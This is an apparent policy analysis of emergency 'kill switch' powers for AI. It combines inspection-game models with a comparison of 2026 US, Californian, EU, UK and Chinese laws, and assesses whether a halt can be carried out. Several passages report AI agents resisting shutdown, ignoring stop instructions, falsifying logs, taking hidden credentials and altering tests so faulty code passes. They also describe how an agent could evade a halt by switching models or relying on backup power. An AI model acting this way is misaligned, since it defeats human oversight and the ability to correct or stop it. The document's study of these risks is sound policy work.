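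Tsebelis argued that it makes no difference whether the police move first. If they patrolled more than the equilibrium rate, the public would stop breaking the law, and the police would then want to patrol less. This is true if the police can change their minds, but a commitment is useful because it stops them from doing so. Avenhaus reaches the opposite result in a model of arms control, where the inspector credibly announces its strategy and the inspected state then obeys the treaty.

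The programme faces the problem that Kydland and Prescott described. Once every developer is careful, each examination finds nothing and still costs $95 million or more. Legislators looking for savings could easily conclude that the programme is a waste of money, even though it is the reason developers are careful.

Developers would also struggle to tell whether the regulator was keeping its promise. At a rate of 6% a year, a developer has a 29% chance of going 20 years without an examination even if the regulator is honest. The regulator could make its commitment easier to check by drawing names in public and publishing the number of examinations it carries out.

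*Commitment versus Flexibility* describes another way commitment can be wasteful. An environmental agency that investigates every case equally deters polluters but does too much enforcement. It could instead adjust its effort to the size of the spill. This flexibility is less attractive for AI if the equivalent of a large spill is a catastrophe, because the regulator would be saving its effort until the harm had already happened.

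### When careful developers are halted too

Real examinations make mistakes. Let *q*1 be the chance that a careless developer suffers a halt in a given year, and *q*0 the chance that a careful one does. Being careless gains *g* but adds (*q*1 − *q*0) × *H* to the expected loss. A developer therefore has a reason to be careful only if

(*q*1 − *q*0) × *H* > *g*.

With *H* at $2 billion and *g* at $100 million, the difference between the two chances has to exceed five percentage points. If the regulator halts 6% of careless developers and no careful ones, the threat works. If it also halts 2% of careful developers, carelessness adds only $80 million to the expected loss, and developers do better by being careless.

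More examinations can make up for small errors. If an examination led to a halt for 90% of careless developers and 10% of careful ones, the regulator would have to examine more than 6.25% of developers instead of 5%. At 60% and 40%, it would have to examine more than a quarter. At 52% and 48%, even examining everyone wouldn't be enough. A larger *H* also widens the gap, but it makes false halts do more harm to careful developers, and some of them might leave the business.

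False alarms can also make the regulator reluctant to inspect. In one of Avenhaus's arms control models, verification costs nothing, but a false alarm hurts both the inspector and the inspected state. If the inspector were sure that the state was obeying the treaty, it would prefer not to verify at all, because any alarm would be false. The state could then cheat. The possibility of false alarms therefore makes perfect compliance unstable, just as a positive *k* does. The book chapter *Inspector Leadership* likewise points out that both sides have an interest in avoiding false alarms.

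Avenhaus shows that commitment can solve this problem too. In another version of the game, the inspector always verifies but announces in advance how sensitive its test will be. A more sensitive test catches more violations but also raises more false alarms. The inspector's best choice is the lowest false-alarm rate at which the state does at least as well by obeying as by violating.

For AI, this means a monitor can be useful for stopping emergencies and still do little to deter carelessness. Suppose that careful developers have an emergency in 1% of years and careless ones in 3%. A regulator that detected and halted every emergency would prevent a lot of harm. But being careless would raise a developer's chance of being halted by only two percentage points a year, which adds an expected cost of $40 million, well short of the $100 million the developer gains. To deter careless developers,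 the regulator would also have to look at how they behaved before anything went wrong.

### Testing the model

Tsebelis's claim that larger penalties don't reduce crime was controversial. He showed that players don't have to be perfectly rational to reach his equilibrium, since people who switch to whatever worked better last time can also reach it. As evidence, he cited a 1978 review for the National Academy of Sciences that had found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime. This is weak support, because the effect might exist but be hard to measure. Later field studies had conflicting results.

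*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) tested the model in a laboratory in Leipzig. The 196 participants were divided into inspectees, who could steal from each other, and inspectors, who could spend points to check for theft. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. Each inspection used 5 points and earned the inspector 10 if it exposed a theft. A thief who was caught lost 6 points in half of the 30 rounds and 25 points in the other half.

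The model predicts a theft rate of 50% at both levels of punishment, with inspections falling from 83% at the lower punishment to 20% at the higher one. In the experiment where the punishment rose halfway through, the middle half of the rounds had theft rates of 54–66% before the change and 33–46% after it, while inspection rates fell from 48–56% to 31–40%. Inspections therefore fell much less than the model predicts, and theft fell, although the model predicts no change. The second experiment, which started with the higher punishment, also had less theft and inspection at that level.

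Rauhut and Junker then simulated players with varying amounts of randomness in their decisions. Players with no randomness matched the theory's predicted rates on average, but their behaviour swung widely around those rates. The simulation matched the human players best when about half of each decision was random. The paper therefore argues that punishment works because people are less strategic than the model assumes. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, adds that people learned only slowly in these situations. Both papers report 196 subjects and very similar designs, so they probably describe the same experiment and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

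A later experiment, Rauhut's *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (2015), is more relevant to the invocation cost. It had 200 people play a similar game and varied how much inspectors stood to gain from inspecting. Stronger incentives led to less theft, as the model predicts, but also to more inspections, which it doesn't predict. Lowering *k* similarly strengthens a regulator's incentive to examine, so the result supports the claim that a lower invocation cost would make developers more careful.

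The experiments therefore support the model's recommendation about *k* better than its prediction that *H* makes no difference. Raising *H* would probably make developers somewhat more careful, though some of the benefit would be lost as the regulator relaxed. However, the experiments used small sums and anonymous players who changed partners every round, which is very different from a few large developers dealing with the same agency for years.

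*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies the game to an AI "solver" and an "auditor" that checks its work. Because people in laboratory experiments depart from the game's equilibrium, the paper evaluates the behaviour these systems learn instead of relying on the equilibrium formula. Its penalties are part of a system's training, so they work quite differently from a legal threat to the company that built the system.

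Players who meet repeatedly may also be able to cooperate. Rauhut and Junker mention William Bianco's 1990 objection to Tsebelis, that the two sides could make a deal in which the inspectee behaves well. In the AI game, the regulator might leave a developer alone as long as no carelessness was discovered. But a careful developer gets the same payoff whether or not the regulator examines it, so it would lose nothing by breaking the deal. The deal could work only if examinations were a serious nuisance even to careful developers, which they may well be in practice.

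The regulator has more to gain from a good reputation. Suppose it has promised to examine 6% of developers, and it skips an examination to save $95 million. If developers find out and stop believing it, its average yearly loss per developer rises from $5.7 million to $100 million and stays there. With a single developer to watch, it is better off keeping its promise as long as it gives each year at least slightly more than half the weight of the year before. With more developers, it has a stronger reason to keep its promise. An agency head about to leave office might still prefer the saving.

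*Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2010) studies this kind of imbalance, with one long-lived inspector facing a population of short-sighted would-be criminals. AI developers are more likely to plan ahead, and there are far fewer of them. With ten developers, the equilibrium would produce one halt every 200 years at the lower *k*, and only one every 20 years even at the higher *k*. With so few halts to go by, developers would have to judge the regulator by its examinations and by what the law allows or requires it to do.

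## Who may order a halt: current law and the 2026 proposals

At the end of November 2026, the United States had no statute specifically for halting AI systems in an emergency. The Commerce Department had used export-control law against Claude Fable 5 in June. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the response of the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who argued that the government had enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent standard for using it. Several proposals would supply a standard, but they differ on who should decide and whether officials must wait until something has gone wrong.

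### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Lieu's office has published a draft dated 13 July.

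The bill before the U.S. Congress covers only large commercial systems. The computing power used to train the system must be an amount that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

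The bill therefore does not cover a system that a developer uses only internally, however dangerous it is. If officials applied the revenue test to each model separately, the bill would also not cover a new model during its first calendar year on sale, because the model earned nothing the year before. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards, and could probably close some of these gaps.

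Within the same 90 days, the Secretary would have to make rules requiring each covered company to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* also lists throttling, disabling single capabilities and switching to a backup, but the draft only obliges the Secretary to consider requiring these. Whether the rules include them would affect how much a halt harms the public. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

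#### What permits an order

The Secretary could order a halt after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. This means that a system has done one of the following:

- sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- killed at least ten people, or caused at least $100 million in economic damage, through conduct that its developer or operator didn't intend
- concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
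- pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario". Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

The bill excludes anything that happens during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to expose a system's flaws) or other structured testing. The breach of Hugging Face that preceded the bill began in a test of an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast points out, so it might not have qualified.

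The Secretary can order a halt only after an incident has happened. The Secretary couldn't halt a widely sold model that had behaved exactly as its developer intended, even if officials had excellent evidence that it could soon help someone release a dangerous virus. If a flaw caused an incident at one company, the Secretary couldn't halt a second company's model that shared the flaw, because an order can go only to the company "at issue".

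If officials wait for an incident before ordering a halt, they have better evidence but can prevent less harm. In the earlier example, $10 billion of harm is at stake and a halt costs $595 million in total. If the emergency is real, halting before any harm occurs saves $9.4 billion after costs. If officials can act only once the emergency is beyond doubt and four-fifths of the harm has happened, a halt saves $1.4 billion.

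For misbehaving systems, though, the trigger is very easy to meet, because three of the four kinds of incident require no harm. A coding agent told to fix a program might instead alter the tests so that the faulty program passes them. Under a literal reading of the bill, that agent is pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. The bill could therefore permit an order over a trivial fault but forbid one against a far more dangerous system that hadn't yet done anything wrong. A better trigger is hard to draft when the companies haven't agreed on a threshold. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response.

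Supporters of a government halt power emphasise speed. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* argues that a developer that noticed a serious problem in another company's system could lose hours or days finding the right people and persuading them to act. It also describes a case in which a regulator has to stop several companies at once. This is a good argument for some government authority, but H.R. 9917 would only partly provide what ControlAI wants, because the bill would require a separate incident for each company. MacKenzie's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed the bill as a commonsense safeguard.

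#### Issuing and challenging an order

The Secretary must act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is part of Homeland Security, and must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither can veto the order. The measures must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The draft sets no standard of proof, and the Secretary can issue the order without a judge's approval or a prior hearing for the company.

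An order could still come late, because a company has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. Homeland Security might hear of it sooner from a victim or the press.

The company must carry out an order as soon as practicable. It must also preserve the model's weights and operating data, tell users how the order may affect them, and confirm that it has complied. Homeland Security must then verify compliance, for instance by inspecting the site. The Secretary must also report to Congress on the incident, the company and the measures ordered, though the draft sets no deadline for the report.

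The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the halt continues in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and the request is denied if the Secretary doesn't respond. A company that used all 48 hours could wait a week and be refused without explanation. It can also petition the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. Courts can usually suspend an agency's order while they consider a challenge, although the draft doesn't mention this.

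The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no condition under which it must be lifted. In theory, a halt that was justified in the first week could continue for months after the company had fixed the fault, unless the Secretary lifted it or a court intervened.

#### Whether the penalties are large enough

A company that violated the law would face a fine of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it violated the emergency provisions. A company that only just met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from the system, so the larger maximum fine would be nearly 15 times what it earns from the system in a day.

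The maximum fine of $20 million a day would matter much less to the largest developers. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in September. That is about $178 million a day for Anthropic and $192 million for OpenAI, so the fine would be little more than a tenth of either company's daily revenue. Both figures are unaudited and cover the whole company, and any one system would earn less. But if a halted system earned more than $20 million a day after running costs, the developer could still profit from defying the order if the fine were the only penalty.

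Homeland Security would also have to give notice and offer a hearing before imposing a fine. Court action may be a greater threat to a company. If the Secretary believes that a company has broken the law or is about to, the Attorney General can ask a federal court to intervene. A company that defied the resulting order would risk being held in contempt, and judges can keep increasing contempt fines until a company complies. This route doesn't let the government act any earlier, because it covers threatened violations of the law, such as a refusal to comply, and a threatened incident isn't a violation.

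The bill also excuses technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. A developer whose shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency might therefore argue that it had committed no violation.

#### The case against the bill

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* gives the objections of Adam Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Thierer thinks the government would be very unlikely to use the power fast enough to stop a computer intrusion, and far more likely to use it wrongly. He also expects companies to meet the official standard and stop there instead of competing on safety, and he fears American developers would fall behind foreign ones that the law doesn't bind.

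The 15-day reporting period supports his doubt about speed, at least for attacks that last hours. His point about a minimum standard applies better to the capability rules than to the halt power. A company that did just enough to pass an inspection of its off switch would still risk a halt order if its system misbehaved, so it would have a reason to do more. The effect on competition with China is hard to judge. A requirement to maintain an off switch shouldn't slow a developer much, but a long halt could.

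Thierer's most serious objection is that a halt power could be misused. He calls a mandatory kill switch over any information technology "extraordinarily dangerous" if abused, and he also raises the First Amendment's protection of free speech. An article in Reason magazine mentions a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which its backers abandoned partly over similar worries. Because the loss-of-control trigger is so broad, a hostile official could probably find an incident to justify a halt. The safeguards are the proportionality requirement, the report to Congress and review by the appeals court, but they offer little protection until the system has already stopped.

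### Leaving the switch with the company

California's legislature passed an earlier kill-switch bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required the largest developers to be able to shut their models down fully, but let them decide whether to do so. Jackson reports in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face criticised the bill, partly for "technically infeasible requirements", while Elon Musk supported it.

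Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'* reports that he called it "well-intentioned" but not the best approach to protecting the public. He then commissioned a group of experts. Their 2025 report recommended keeping the bill's whistleblower protections but, as Jackson notes, didn't mention a kill switch.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, revived the idea in Congress with his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. The company would decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block. The Turkish broadcaster A News reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. Paul said an open-ended mandate could reach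 search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into the analysis of drug prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the dangers of superintelligent AI, and Kennedy replied that another study could cause more delay. The day before Kennedy's request, Stanciuc (2026) had reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected none of their AI bills to move.

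The cost and revenue tests in H.R. 9917 exclude most medical software, which partly addresses Paul's concern. But a prescription tool that runs on a covered model would still stop working if that model were halted.

Leaving the decision with the company prevents political misuse, and the company usually knows most about its own system. But the company also bears the developer's loss from a halt, which was $2 billion in the last section's example. If it also took full account of the $500 million public cost and a $95 million invocation cost, it would need a 26% chance of an emergency to justify halting, compared with about 6% for an outside official.

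Many companies would be less public-spirited than that. If a company expected to pay for only a tenth of the $10 billion harm and ignored everyone else's losses, it wouldn't halt even if it were certain of an emergency, because halting would cost it more than $2 billion and save it only $1 billion. If it were liable for all the harm, it would halt once the chance of an emergency reached about 21%. SB 1047 would have moved companies in that direction by making them liable for harm that caused mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, according to *California Governor’s Report Sidesteps AI Liability* (Stein and Harris, 2025). A bill that requires only a switch doesn't change a company's reasons for not halting. Reputation and ordinary lawsuits may give it some reason to halt, though a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

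### Acting on an imminent threat

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would let the federal government act sooner than H.R. 9917 would. Its lead sponsors are Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a frontier model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines this as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending", so officials wouldn't have to wait for an incident. Because the power covers development, it could also stop a training run.

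PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* puts the threshold for harm much higher, however, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

California's latest proposal also relies on imminent danger. In 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents but gave the state no power to halt anything. On 18 September 2026, after a series of attacks by AI agents, he ordered state agencies to recommend stronger rules, including a kill switch. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes this as a change of position since his veto two years earlier.

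The result was *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report dated 16 November. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that state officials could order a halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger passed. After every order, the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate what happened and update its safety guidance.

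The developer would get the first chance to act. *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, explains that officials would step in only when there was a grave danger and the company was unable or unwilling to contain it. This gives careful developers a strong assurance, because they can avoid an order by halting their own systems. It could also delay a halt. Suppose there is an even chance of a $10 billion emergency, and a quarter of the harm would occur while officials gave the company a day to respond. If the company did nothing, that day would cost $1.25 billion on average. Officials could reduce the loss by treating a few hours of inaction as a refusal, if the eventual law allowed it.

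Much of the report concerns how officials would get their evidence. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days, and imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours. Licensed auditors would test the models and give the state their unredacted findings. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told state senators that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. An auditor who fears losing a client may soften a warning, and officials who rely on that auditor would then miss emergencies, no matter how broad their legal powers were. The report suggests that the state could assign auditors itself.

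These are only recommendations. California legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law. A proposed ballot measure would go further. According to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, it would create a commission that could issue emergency orders and, in limited circumstances, delay increases in a system's capabilities.

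As introduced, the federal FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. BillTrack50's summary of the bill doesn't list emergency shutdowns among the forbidden subjects. California might therefore keep the authority to order a halt but lose the reports and audits it would use to decide when to order one. Trahan proposed on 19 November to keep state laws that protect people more than the federal one, but she hadn't published new bill text by the end of the month. Lieu also wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed.

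### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already lets the European Commission restrict general-purpose models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026.

The European Commission would normally begin by requesting documents from the developer. If those weren't enough, it could evaluate the model. A panel of independent scientists can also alert it to risks. The Commission's AI Office may then open a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission makes binding. If this fails, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever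 is higher.

For a company with $65 billion in revenue, 3% would be $1.95 billion. Maximum fines under H.R. 9917 would take 98 days to reach that sum.

The Commission can act before an incident occurs. It can demand measures against a systemic risk only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Act doesn't repeat that condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, and requires only that the step be "necessary and appropriate". Dialogue with the developer is optional. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, but the Commission can shorten or skip this period in urgent cases. The power covers only the European market, so a withdrawn model could keep running elsewhere. It is only a few months old, so there is hardly any practice to judge it by.

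Britain has no halt power written for frontier AI, but the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations with almost the same reach as an Act of Parliament. These could probably include an order to stop an AI system. Ministers can use the power when an event that has occurred or is about to occur threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The regulations must be urgent and necessary, and existing law must be inadequate or too slow. They lapse after 30 days at most, or seven days after ministers present them to Parliament if both Houses haven't approved them.

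China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI let regulators order a company to suspend a service if it commits a serious violation or refuses to correct one. This is an ordinary regulatory power that doesn't require an emergency, and the violation can be a breach of the rules on permitted content. The measures cover services for the public in China and exclude research that a developer hasn't released to the public.

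### How much each power costs to invoke

The table compares these laws and proposals. Two of them leave the decision with the company, so there is no government order to review or defy.

| Law or proposal | Invoker | Trigger | Evidence | Speed | Review | Expiry | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident that has occurred | Secretary's determination | As soon as practicable; no prior hearing | Petition within 48 hours; appeals court | None | Up to $20 million a day |
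| AI Emergency Button Act (blocked) | Company | Company's decision | Company's judgement | Company's choice | No order to review | No order to expire | No order to defy |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Company | Company's decision | Company's judgement | Company's choice | No order to review | No order to expire | Liability for very large harms |
| California report (recommendation) | State officials | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control, and developer fails to act | Compelling evidence | Immediate | Court can suspend the order | When the imminent danger passes | For legislators to decide |
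| EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission | Restriction is "necessary and appropriate" | Documents, evaluations and expert alerts | Usually at least ten working days' notice | EU courts | None | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, if higher |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act (in force) | Monarch on ministers' advice, or a senior minister | Emergency that has occurred or is about to | Government satisfied that the legal conditions hold | Can be immediate | Parliament and courts | 30 days at most | Up to three months in prison, or a fine |
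| China's 2023 measures (in force) | Regulators | Serious or uncorrected violation | Finding of a violation | Can follow a refusal to correct | Appeal under general administrative law | None | Under other laws, depending on the violation |

H.R. 9917 would make an order fairly easy to issue. Consulting two other officials could take a phone call, and the hearing comes only before a fine. Most of *k* arises later, when Homeland Security has to verify the halt, report to Congress and defend itself in court. The rule that silence counts as refusal saves the Secretary the work of answering a petition, but it may create more work later, because American courts often overturn agency decisions that lack adequate reasons. The order also has no expiry date, so the Secretary never has to justify renewing it but gets the blame for every extra day the system stays off.

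California's officials would face a higher *k* at the start. They would need compelling evidence, proof that the developer had failed to act and a reason for rejecting milder measures, and they might have to defend all of this in court within days. The compulsory investigation would raise *k* further, even when a halt was plainly justified. But auditors and developers would do much of the fact-finding before any emergency began. This would make it easier for an honest official to build a case, without making a baseless one any easier to defend.

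The European procedure is probably the most laborious if the Commission follows every step, particularly when it has to evaluate a complex model itself. It could skip several steps in an emergency, but it would then have less evidence to show a court. Britain's requirements are mostly political. Ministers must declare in effect that the country faces an emergency and then win votes in both Houses within a week of presenting the regulations. The automatic expiry makes that decision easier, since a mistaken halt can't continue unnoticed.

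Chinese regulators appear to have the lowest *k*, because they can order a halt over an ordinary violation without showing that anyone is in danger. This makes the threat of a halt easy to believe, but it gives a developer less reason to spend money on preventing catastrophes specifically. A company that could lose its service over forbidden content may sensibly spend the money on filtering content instead.

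*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) criticises the American proposals for leaving it dangerously unclear who decides, what stops and when a halt is justified. H.R. 9917 is fairly clear about who decides but much less clear about when a halt is justified, because the same trigger covers a cheating coding agent and a system that is copying its own weights. An official who ordered a halt in the milder case would have the legal authority, but Congress or the court might still find the response disproportionate, and that risk adds to *k*.

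## Whether an ordered halt can be carried out

Most of the laws and bills in the last section require a company to stop its system but let it choose the method. How well that method works determines *e*, the share of the harm that a halt prevents.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points out that refineries and chemical plants have standardised emergency shutdown systems. AI doesn't yet have an equivalent. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress on 15 September 2026, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for controlling AI agents, according to ITPro. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies are already building emergency brakes, but that researchers don't know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

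### Stopping a model on its developer's servers

A halt is easiest to carry out when the model's weights exist only on servers the developer owns or rents. Developers don't seem to publish how long a complete stop takes, so most of the times below are rough estimates based on how large online services usually work.

The developer first has to check that the order is genuine, because forging one would be an easy way to take a competitor offline. A call to a known official could settle this in minutes, but it could take hours if the order arrives at night and nobody on duty has seen one before.

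The developer then blocks its customers' accounts and the digital keys that their programs use to connect. It can refuse new requests within minutes, although some services issue passes that stay valid for an hour or so without another check. Access that nobody knows about is a bigger problem. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), notes that AI agents have already acquired and used accounts and credentials unknown to their operators. Blocking customers also doesn't stop agents that the developer runs itself, like the test agents that broke into Hugging Face.

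Next, the developer has to end the model's processes in every data centre. The Indian Express explains that no single switch shuts everything down, because the machines are spread over many sites, with backup systems that save the work if one site fails. The software that manages such services typically restarts anything that crashes, so if an engineer kills the running copies without first changing that software's instructions, they may return within seconds. Cloud companies that sell access to the model also have to end the processes on their own machines. A well-prepared developer could perhaps finish in under an hour, but one that has to track down the right person at each cloud company would need much longer.

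Stopping a model doesn't stop the programs that use it. An agent consists of a model and a "harness", the program that gives the model memory, tools and instructions. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor quoted in *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, says a harness can be as short as 20 or 30 lines of code and run on any computer. If one company's model stops responding, the harness can switch to another company's model, including a Chinese one. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a halt.

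That seems too pessimistic for most emergencies. He reasons that a model without its harness has no personality and therefore can't be rogue, but the weights also affect what an agent tends to do and how well it does it. An agent that was breaking into banks with the best hacking model would be less dangerous with a weaker one. An agent's ability to switch models would matter more if the danger came from the instructions in the harness and any competent model could follow them.

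Telling an agent to stop may not work. In early 2026 Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure that agents behave as intended, watched her own agent delete her emails in bulk. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent continued despite her repeated instructions, and that she had to force it to stop. Tests have also found some models interfering with attempts to shut them down. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) treats this finding as a reason to plan for losing control as well as trying to prevent it. A reliable halt therefore can't depend on the agent's cooperation. The operator needs to be able to revoke the agent's login rights or shut down the machine it runs on.

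The developer also has to preserve the weights and logs so that investigators can find out what happened, and this can delay the halt. Cutting the power erases the machines' working memory, including some record of what the agents were doing, but copying that memory first gives the agents more time to do harm. The saved weights also need protection from theft, and RAND's 2025 study of loss-of-control emergencies recommended stronger security for weights.

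The hardest step to finish is verifying that the model has stopped. The developer can show that its own servers are no longer running the model, and a sharp fall in their electricity use would help confirm this independently. But the developer can't easily show that no copy is running elsewhere. If the model has falsified the logs, the record of what happened on the developer's own machines may also be wrong.

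The longest delay may come before anyone gives the order. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of Representative Ted Lieu, OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days during the Hugging Face incident. Suppose an attack would do harm at a steady rate for five days if it weren't halted, and nobody notices it for the first four. An instant halt would prevent 20% of the harm, and a halt that took two hours would prevent about 18%. Noticing the attack a day earlier would prevent another 20%, far more than the 2% or so gained by making the halt instant.

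### Cutting the electricity

If the developer can't or won't stop the system, officials could try to shut off its machines. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, said in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that this could be "trivially easy" for a single building. But Colgan and colleagues concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the US could cut the power both quickly and legally.

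The Brown paper lists the possible responses in order of escalation. Developers and the businesses that deploy their models first try to detect the problem, then revoke the agent's credentials and disconnect it from networks, and then shut down the model. If that fails, the data centre's operator can shut down the building, or officials can compel internet companies to cut the building's connections. Disconnecting the building from the electricity grid comes last because it is the least precise and most expensive response.

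The paper's hypothetical case involves a moderately dangerous agent on identifiable hardware, rather than a threat to civilisation, which might lead officials to quickly disregard legal obstacles. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines in a colocation centre, a building that houses several companies' computers. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It creates new credentials for itself and gives the firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The developer can't intervene because its licence gives it no control over the adapted agent or the machines.

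Colgan and colleagues list four reasons why the earlier responses might all fail: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the agent has compromised the monitoring and credentials, or people cannot agree in time that the situation is serious enough. A capable agent could cause all of these by deceiving or threatening the people involved, which makes it risky to rely on the number of safeguards. If each of five responses failed independently one time in five, all five would fail together about once in 3,000 emergencies, but they could fail together much more often if the agent were causing the failures.

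The paper also identifies five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including the difficulty of finding the machines, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the sites that could run a dangerous agent are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it.

Cutting a data centre's grid power may not shut it down, because data centres are designed to keep running on backup power. The paper mentions two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they had lost their grid connection. *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* (Gottlieb) describes a fire in the summer of 2025 that knocked out a substation in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres. The centres that depended on the substation ran on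 backup power for several days. The government also relies on this ability. In July 2026 the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to switch to their generators during a heatwave (Hale 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

Some new data centres will hardly use the grid, so disconnecting them from it might achieve very little. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count by the risk-analysis firm Occam Edge of 12 projects that plan to get most of their electricity on site, with a combined announced capacity of about 10.6 gigawatts. Losing the main on-site supply may not stop a data centre either. When gas turbines at a small off-grid centre in Virginia failed for 24 hours in July, the centre ran on diesel generators.

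Electricity companies are also gaining some control over AI sites by contract, although the purpose is to reduce demand when the grid is strained. OpenAI's planned campus in Georgia would use about 3,200 megawatts, and the local utility could cut up to 1,000 of them when demand is high, according to NetNewsLedger's *OpenAI offers to reduce data-centre demand when power grids are strained* (2026). That would leave more than two-thirds of the campus's supply, easily enough to keep a dangerous model running. However, OpenAI wants such agreements to specify how much power a site can give up, how quickly and for how long, and an emergency order would need the same details.

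Colgan and colleagues find that if private firms won't act voluntarily, the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts. A court could order a data centre operator to act, but this would take time. The legal powers to make internet companies cut a site's connections are unsuited to the purpose, untested, or both. There are also many companies to reach, and the agent might need only one remaining connection.

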